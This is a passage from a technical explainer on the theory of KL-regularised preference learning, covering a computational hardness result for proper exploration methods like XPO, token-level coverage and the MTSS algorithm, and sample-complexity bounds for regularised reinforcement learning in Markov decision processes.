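- a number of reward queries polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and
- a running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The reward range is 1, and the result holds even with strong access, where the learner can sample from any π_θ. XPO satisfies the first condition, so it cannot satisfy the second. Under strong access, sampling from π_θ takes only one query, so the slow step must be minimising the loss.

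| Algorithm | Reward queries | Running time | Proper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online DPO | Polynomial in C | Polynomial in C | Yes |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Not polynomial in exp(1/β), under the hypothesis | Yes |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(β·min{ε, β}) | Polynomial in C | No |

### Turning a formula into a training problem

The proof starts from Max-k-DNF, a problem with d true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause specifies values for up to k variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause only if it matches all of those values. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

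Foster and colleagues convert such a formula into a training problem with one prompt:

- Each clause becomes a response. Its feature vector has 1/k for every variable the clause requires to be true, −1/k for every variable it requires to be false, and 0 elsewhere. With k = 3 and d = 5, the clause "x₁ true, x₂ false, x₅ true" becomes (1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 1/3).
- One extra response, the null response, has a feature vector of zeros and a reward of 0.
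- The hidden parameter θ* is a best assignment, written with 1 for true and −1 for false. A full-length clause that θ* satisfies has reward 1, and each mismatch lowers the reward by 2/k. (A small adjustment then keeps all rewards between 0 and 1.)
- The reference policy gives the null response with probability 1 − exp(−1/β) and divides the rest equally among the clauses.

The learner can use any θ with entries between −1 and 1. Under π_θ, a clause that θ fully satisfies has weight 1/m, because the factor exp(1/β) from its reward cancels its low reference probability. Each mismatch multiplies the weight by exp(−2/(kβ)). At k = 5 and β = 0.02, this factor is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so almost all the probability on clauses is on fully satisfied ones.

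| Policy (k = 5, β = 0.02) | Probability of drawing any clause |
| --- | --- |
| θ satisfies 10% of the clauses | 9% |
| θ satisfies one clause in a million | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Reference policy | 2 × 10⁻²² |

A proper learner gets useful feedback only when it draws a clause, because the null response always has reward 0. The learner is unlikely to draw a clause unless θ already satisfies a substantial share of them, and finding such a θ is the original Max-k-DNF problem.

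After XPO's first round, the learner has almost certainly compared the null response with itself, so the loss is a constant plus α times the log-probability of the null response. Minimising this loss means finding the θ that puts the most probability on clauses, which is essentially an assignment that satisfies as many of them as possible. If the learner could solve this problem, XPO would explore very well on its next draw.

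### Using a fast learner to solve the formula

To complete the proof, suppose a fast proper learner exists. Someone with a formula could run it on the corresponding training problem, except that computing the rewards requires θ*, which is the unknown solution. Foster and colleagues get around this by answering every reward query with 0. Let N be the number of reward queries. There are two cases:

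- **Every policy that the learner explores with gives clauses a probability of at most 1/(4N).** Then with probability at least 3/4 the learner sends only null responses, and the answer of 0 is always correct. The learner therefore behaves as it would with the true rewards, and its final policy is usually near-optimal. By the formula for suboptimality as a KL divergence, this policy must draw clauses almost as often as π* does. The signs of its θ then satisfy at least a sixteenth of the guaranteed share of clauses.
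- **Some policy gives clauses a higher probability.** The zeros may now be wrong, but this no longer matters. The signs of that policy's θ already satisfy at least about 1/(16N) of the clauses.

In both cases, checking every θ the learner used gives a reasonably good assignment. If N is polynomial in d, this is enough to distinguish formulas with an assignment that satisfies at least 1/d of the clauses from formulas where every assignment satisfies a much smaller share. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm as fast as the supposed learner can make this distinction.

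The argument depends on the limit on reward queries, because if N could be as large as exp(1/β), the second case would guarantee only a negligible share of clauses. The argument also assumes that the final policy belongs to the class, so that there is a θ to check. If the learner's final policy is outside the class, one can first train a linear softmax policy to imitate it, which is computationally easy for this class.

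### How this differs from the coverage bound

The coverage bound needs no unproved hypothesis, but a learner with time for about C draws can overcome it by finding the hidden response.

In the Max-k-DNF problem, only θ* is hidden. The problem would still be hard if the learner knew the full list of responses, all their features and their exact probabilities under every π_θ. The theorem also holds when each draw comes with its log-probability, which makes the hidden response in the earlier construction easy to find. Since C is at most exp(1/β) when R_max = 1, the learner has enough time to draw clauses from π_ref, but a proper learner can't select those clauses and send them for scoring.

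SpannerSampling can be fast because it checks features before requesting scores. A moderate number of scored clauses then determines θ* in every direction that matters, so the learner never has to search for an assignment that satisfies many clauses.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the hard problems in its proof have extreme parameters. The proof sets k to a multiple of log d, β to 1/(k²·log(16d)) and ε to β/(16d²). Taking k = log d, which is about 7 at d = 1,000, gives β ≈ 0.002 and ε ≈ 10⁻¹⁰. If the best assignment satisfies 1/d of the clauses, π_ref is already within β/d, or about two millionths, of the optimum. The theorem therefore does not rule out a proper method that is fast for a fixed, moderate ε.

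The allowed running time is also enormous, since exp(1/β) is about 10²⁰⁶ at these values. SpannerSampling's guarantee therefore has no practical use on this problem either. Trying all 2^1000 assignments would take even longer, about 10³⁰¹ steps. The gap widens as d grows because exp(1/β) increases much more slowly than 2^d. This is why the proof needs a hypothesis stronger than P ≠ NP.

Gradient training with XPO's loss runs without difficulty on language models, but nobody knows how close it gets to the minimum. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* reports three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the exploration term. According to the paper, win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains may be noise.

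The definition of proper exploration is also narrow. It generally excludes methods that draw a pool of responses and then choose which to send for feedback, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* does, even if every response in the pool comes from a trained policy. The theorem does not apply to these methods, but they may still be inefficient.

The proof also relies on the policies being linear softmax, where one vector θ controls the probability of every clause. A more flexible policy might be able to raise the probability of a single clause without satisfying any others, and could then get a score for it. Foster and colleagues leave open whether another loss, perhaps with a penalty other than KL, could train a kind of policy that explores efficiently. Truncation in SpannerSampling, a small change to the linear softmax form, already helps, but they know of no general principle for policies that are not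 linear.

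## How sequence length and multi-step decisions enter the cost

The results so far treat a whole response as one action. A language model produces a response one token at a time, and a learner that uses this structure can sometimes avoid needing data or computation that grows exponentially with the response's length. To do so, it needs features that indicate whether an unfinished response is likely to become a good one.

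### Coverage of sequences and of tokens

Let a response y = (a₁, …, a_H) consist of H tokens. The probability of y under either π_ref or π* is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the prefix (the tokens before it). The ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is therefore a product of H per-token ratios. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, written C_tok here, as the largest per-token ratio over all prompts and prefixes, so the sequence-level coefficient C is at most C_tok^H.

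Suppose a response is a code of 20 tokens. π_ref chooses each token from two equally likely options, and only one sequence earns a reward of 1. The reference policy produces this sequence with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, while at β = 0.05 the optimal policy π* produces it 99.8% of the time. For each token in the sequence, the ratio of π* to π_ref is just under 2, because π* raises a probability of one half to nearly one. Multiplying the 20 ratios gives C ≈ 1.05 million.

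Smaller ratios also compound, so a ratio of 1.1 per token becomes about 14,000 over 100 tokens. C still cannot exceed exp(R_max/β), so it can reach 2^H only if β is below about R_max/(0.69H). With R_max = 1, this threshold is 0.072 for 20 tokens and 0.0014 for 1,000.

C_tok can also be larger than C, because its definition includes prefixes that π* almost never produces. Suppose half the responses from π_ref start with a token that guarantees a reward of 1. The other half start badly, and after a bad start only one continuation in 10,000 recovers, and it receives a reward of 0.9. At β = 0.05, π* almost always starts well, so C is about 2. But after a bad start π* would almost always produce the recovering continuation, so C_tok is about 10,000.

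### Restarting from unfinished responses

A learner can benefit from token-level coverage if it can restart from a prefix. In Foster and colleagues' access model, the learner supplies a prompt and a prefix, then receives one next token from π_ref and a feature vector for the extended prefix. This is easy with a language model because it can continue any text.

Suppose that in the code example the feature is 1 for a correct token after a correct prefix and 0 otherwise. The learner can draw first tokens until the feature is 1, keep that token, and repeat this for each later token. Each correct token takes two draws on average, so the whole code takes about 40 draws. Drawing complete responses from π_ref until one is correct would take about a million attempts, or 21 million tokens.

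The multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, which Foster and colleagues call MTSS, combines restarts with learning backwards from the last token. It uses a regularised value for each prefix:

Q(prefix) = β·log(average of exp(r/β) over the ways π_ref could complete the prefix).

The optimal policy chooses the next token a with probability proportional to π_ref(a|prefix)·exp(Q(prefix, a)/β). This is the same closed form as before, with Q in place of the reward. MTSS estimates it in the following way:

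- For the last token, Q is simply the reward of the complete response, so the algorithm fits the policy for that position first.
- For an earlier token, it uses the policies already fitted for later positions to complete the response. The reward minus the later KL penalties then provides information about Q.
- At each position it keeps a small set of informative prefixes, whose features show where its estimates are reliable. It can return to these prefixes and continue from them.

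The guarantee, Theorem 5.1, assumes that π* is itself a token-by-token linear softmax policy. This means that Q is linear in the features at every position, apart from a term that is the same for every next token. Under this assumption MTSS reaches suboptimality ε with

- a number of reward queries polynomial in d, H, B and 1/ε, and
- a number of token draws polynomial in C_tok and the number of reward queries,

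where B limits the length of each position's parameter vector. The sequence-level coefficient C does not appear.

The theorem does not specify the exponents in its polynomial bound. Foster and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say that its polynomial dependence is much worse than SpannerSampling's. It therefore shows that exponential growth with length is avoidable under this assumption, but it does not show how long a response must be before MTSS is the better choice.

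A step can also be longer than a token, because the bounds do not depend on how many actions are possible. If a proof needs ten lemmas and the model finds each one in 2% of attempts, a complete proof appears about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. Finding the lemmas one at a time takes about 500 attempts, if the learner can tell when a lemma is correct.

### Why linear rewards are not enough

In the single-step theory, a linear reward makes π* a linear softmax policy, but this is no longer true when the softmax operates token by token.

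The code example shows why. Its reward is linear even if the only nonzero feature is one at the last position that equals 1 when the code is complete. All prefixes then have the same features at the first 19 positions, so a token-by-token linear softmax policy must leave those choices at 50–50. But π* gives the right first token 99.9% of the time at β = 0.05, so no choice of parameters can represent it, and the theorem for MTSS does not apply. The learner also gets no sign of progress until it happens to complete the code, so it again needs about a million attempts.

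Adding a feature that marks right prefixes would fix this example, but in general the missing feature is Q, which depends on the unknown rewards of all possible completions. Linear rewards are enough in special cases, such as when each token earns its own reward and earlier tokens don't affect later choices or rewards. The future then adds the same amount to Q for every next token, and this amount cancels.

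When only the sequence-level assumption holds, the original SpannerSampling still works. It joins the feature vectors from all H positions into one vector of length dH. The bound on reward queries grows by a factor of H², and the bound on token draws by H⁵ for the same C. For 20 tokens, these factors are 400 and 3.2 million. The algorithm can run because it samples only from π_ref. In general, even a model that can sample each token from any linear softmax policy cannot directly sample a complete response from the sequence-level policy π_θ.

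### When the environment is random

In text generation, the next state is always the old prefix plus the chosen token. In a general Markov decision process (MDP), the next state can be random, as when an agent calls a search engine or waits for a user to reply. The learner must then learn the transition probabilities as well as, or instead of, the rewards. A KL penalty applies at every step.

With multiple steps, the suboptimality of a policy is β times the sum of its KL divergences from π* at the states it visits. Small errors at each step therefore still add little suboptimality, and the fast rate of 1/(βε) remains possible. This rate does not show how the sample count depends on H, the number of steps.

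Tiapkin and colleagues proved early fast-rate bounds in 2023 and 2024. According to Zhao and colleagues, these bounds are of order H⁵S²A/(βε) for tabular problems with S states and A actions, and H⁵d²/(βε) for linear models. They apply when the learner plays episodes only to find a good policy, and its performance along the way does not matter.

Zhao and colleagues then proved a logarithmic regret bound, which also limits the losses during learning. Their algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, extends the optimistic single-step method to many steps. Its regret is of order

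(H²/β) × eluder dimension × log N × log T,

where the eluder dimension is now that of the class of value functions. The covering number N must cover the exploration bonuses as well as the value functions, because an optimistic estimate at one step becomes part of the target for the step before. Like the single-step bound, this one needs no coverage assumption.

The table compares the resulting counts with two later results. The last column uses H = 10, S = 100, A = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and omits constants and logarithms.

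| Result | Data available to the learner | Upper bound | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Episodes it plays | H⁵S²A/(βε) | 10¹³ |
| Zhao and colleagues | Episodes it plays | H² × eluder dimension × log N/(βε) | Depends on the class |
| Liu | Transitions from any state and action | SAH³/(ε·max{ε, β}) | 10⁹ |
| Hao and colleagues | A fixed set of episodes | H⁷SAC*/(βε) | 10¹³ × C* |

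Here C* is a coverage coefficient for states and actions. The papers define H and S differently, so differences between the rows do not come entirely from the algorithms or the data.

### The exact power of the horizon

Liu proves the only result in the table with a matching lower bound. The setting is tabular, with K state-action pairs and known rewards between 0 and 1 per step. A factor γ discounts future rewards, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps. The learner has a generative model, so it can choose any state and action and sample the next state. Because the rewards are known, the count includes only these next-state samples and no reward queries.

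The algorithm draws the same number of samples for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and computes the best penalised policy for the estimated model. It needs on the order of

KH³/(ε·max{ε, β}) + KH

samples, up to logarithms. No algorithm can improve on the first term when ε is below a constant times min{H, H²/β}, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the earlier ones. The fast rate applies when ε is below β, as in single-step problems.

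The best previous bound was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(βε). With H = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 10⁷ and 10⁸ samples per pair, and the new bound is 10⁶. At ε = 0.0001, the bound falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸, an improvement by the maximum factor of H².

A simple example shows where H³ comes from. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and ends with probability about 1/H at each step, so its value is about H. After N samples, the learner can estimate this probability to within about 1/√(HN). An error of Δ in the probability changes the value by about H²Δ, so the value estimate is off by about √(H³/N). If the learner must choose between two such states, it can confuse them when their values differ by this amount. By the earlier two-response calculation, the resulting loss is about √(H³/N) under a weak penalty and H³/(βN) under a strong one.

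This example has only one real decision. If there is a decision at every step, simply adding a loss of H³/(βN) for each of the H steps gives H⁴/(βN). Liu shows that this sum counts the same errors repeatedly, because the value error at one state comes from the transition errors that follow it. A trajectory's total error is the sum of uncorrelated errors from its steps, so its variance is the sum of their variances. That variance is of order H³/N, which makes the total loss over all steps only about H³/(βN).

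Simulations on the two-option problem agree with the theory. With H = 40, the loss fell as 1/√N until N reached about H³/β², and then as 1/N. In the 1/N regime, the loss grew as H^3.02 for H between 20 and 320.

The H³ scaling depends on revisiting the same uncertain state, because one estimation error then counts many times. When Liu replaced each loop with a chain of separate states, the leading constant grew only as H^2.06. H² may therefore be the better guide for an agent whose state includes its full history, since it never returns to an earlier state. However, such an agent has so many possible states that a bound proportional to K is of little use.

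The worst-case bound can also be very loose for ordinary problems. On a randomly generated problem with ten states, three actions, H = 10 and β = 0.1, the leading constant was 0.52, compared with H³/β = 10,000.

As in the single-step case, the fast rate gives no advantage when the goal is to maximise reward without the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy, getting within ε of the best unpenalised policy requires β of about ε/(H·log A), which brings the count back to KH³/ε².

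A generative model gives a learner stronger access than playing episodes does, so the lower bound also applies to learners that play episodes in the same discounted setting. It does not account for any extra data they need to reach informative states. Liu leaves open the online setting, the exponent of H for fixed datasets, and all non-tabular settings. When β is above about H, targets between about H²/β and H³/β are also unresolved.

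### Why reweighting whole trajectories is different

For a single response, π* is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). One can also reweight whole trajectories, for example by sampling many from π_ref and keeping each with probability proportional to exp(total reward/β). This gives the optimal penalised policy if the environment is deterministic, but in a random environment it also favours trajectories in which the agent was lucky.

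Liu illustrates this with a choice between a safe action worth H/4 and a gamble that pays about H with probability q. The gamble's expected value is qH, but under trajectory reweighting its value is about β·log(1 − q + q·exp(H/β)). If q = exp(−H/(2β)), the second value is about H/2, so the reweighted policy prefers the gamble.

At H/β = 32, q is about one in nine million. A learner needs millions of samples to distinguish q from zero, and the reweighted policy depends on whether q is zero. Learning that policy therefore takes a number of samples exponential in H/β. The penalised optimum hardly changes with q, and the polynomial bound above applies to it.

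### Learning from recorded episodes

Hao and colleagues study Q-learning on a fixed set of episodes. For each recorded transition, the algorithm moves its estimate for that state and action towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With the KL penalty, the next state's value is β times the log of the average of exp(Q/β) under π_ref, instead of the usual maximum of Q over actions.

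For the plain version, they prove a bound of order

H⁸SAC*·exp(H(H+1)/β)/(βε)

recorded transitions. The exponent contains H² because errors can grow at every step as the algorithm passes estimates backwards. Setting β = H² limits the exponential factor to at most e², or about 7.4, but this is a very strong penalty. No action is then more than e^(1/H) times as likely under π* as under π_ref, which for ten steps is an increase of about 11%.

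The reference policy may then already meet the target. Liu proves that the reference policy's suboptimality is at most H³/(8β), which is H/8 at β = H². Applying the same argument to each step of a fixed-length episode and summing gives a bound of about H³/(24β). The table shows the exact sum for H = 10, where the total reward is at most 10.

| β | exp(H(H+1)/β) | Largest possible suboptimality of π_ref |
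| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 × 10⁴⁷ | 10 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

At β = 100, a learner with a target of 0.5 needs no data. If the only reward is a score between 0 and 1 at the end, as is common in language-model training, the upper bound on the suboptimality of π_ref is much lower, at H/(8β), or 0.0125 at β = 100. The problem is not trivial for smaller targets, but even a perfect solution would differ little from the reference policy.

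Pessimism removes the exponential factor. Hao and colleagues prove that on the order of H⁷SAC*/(βε) transitions are enough with pessimism, even if β is not large. Here C* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π* reaches a given state and action and how often the policy that collected the data does. However, C* can also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The 20-token code can be written as a table of at most 80 state-action pairs, where the state is only the position and whether every token so far is right. If π_ref collected the data, C* is still about a million at β = 0.05, because only one recorded episode in a million reaches the end with every token right. With a generative model, the learner can request a transition from any pair directly. The transitions are deterministic, so the learner needs at most 80 samples to learn all of them.
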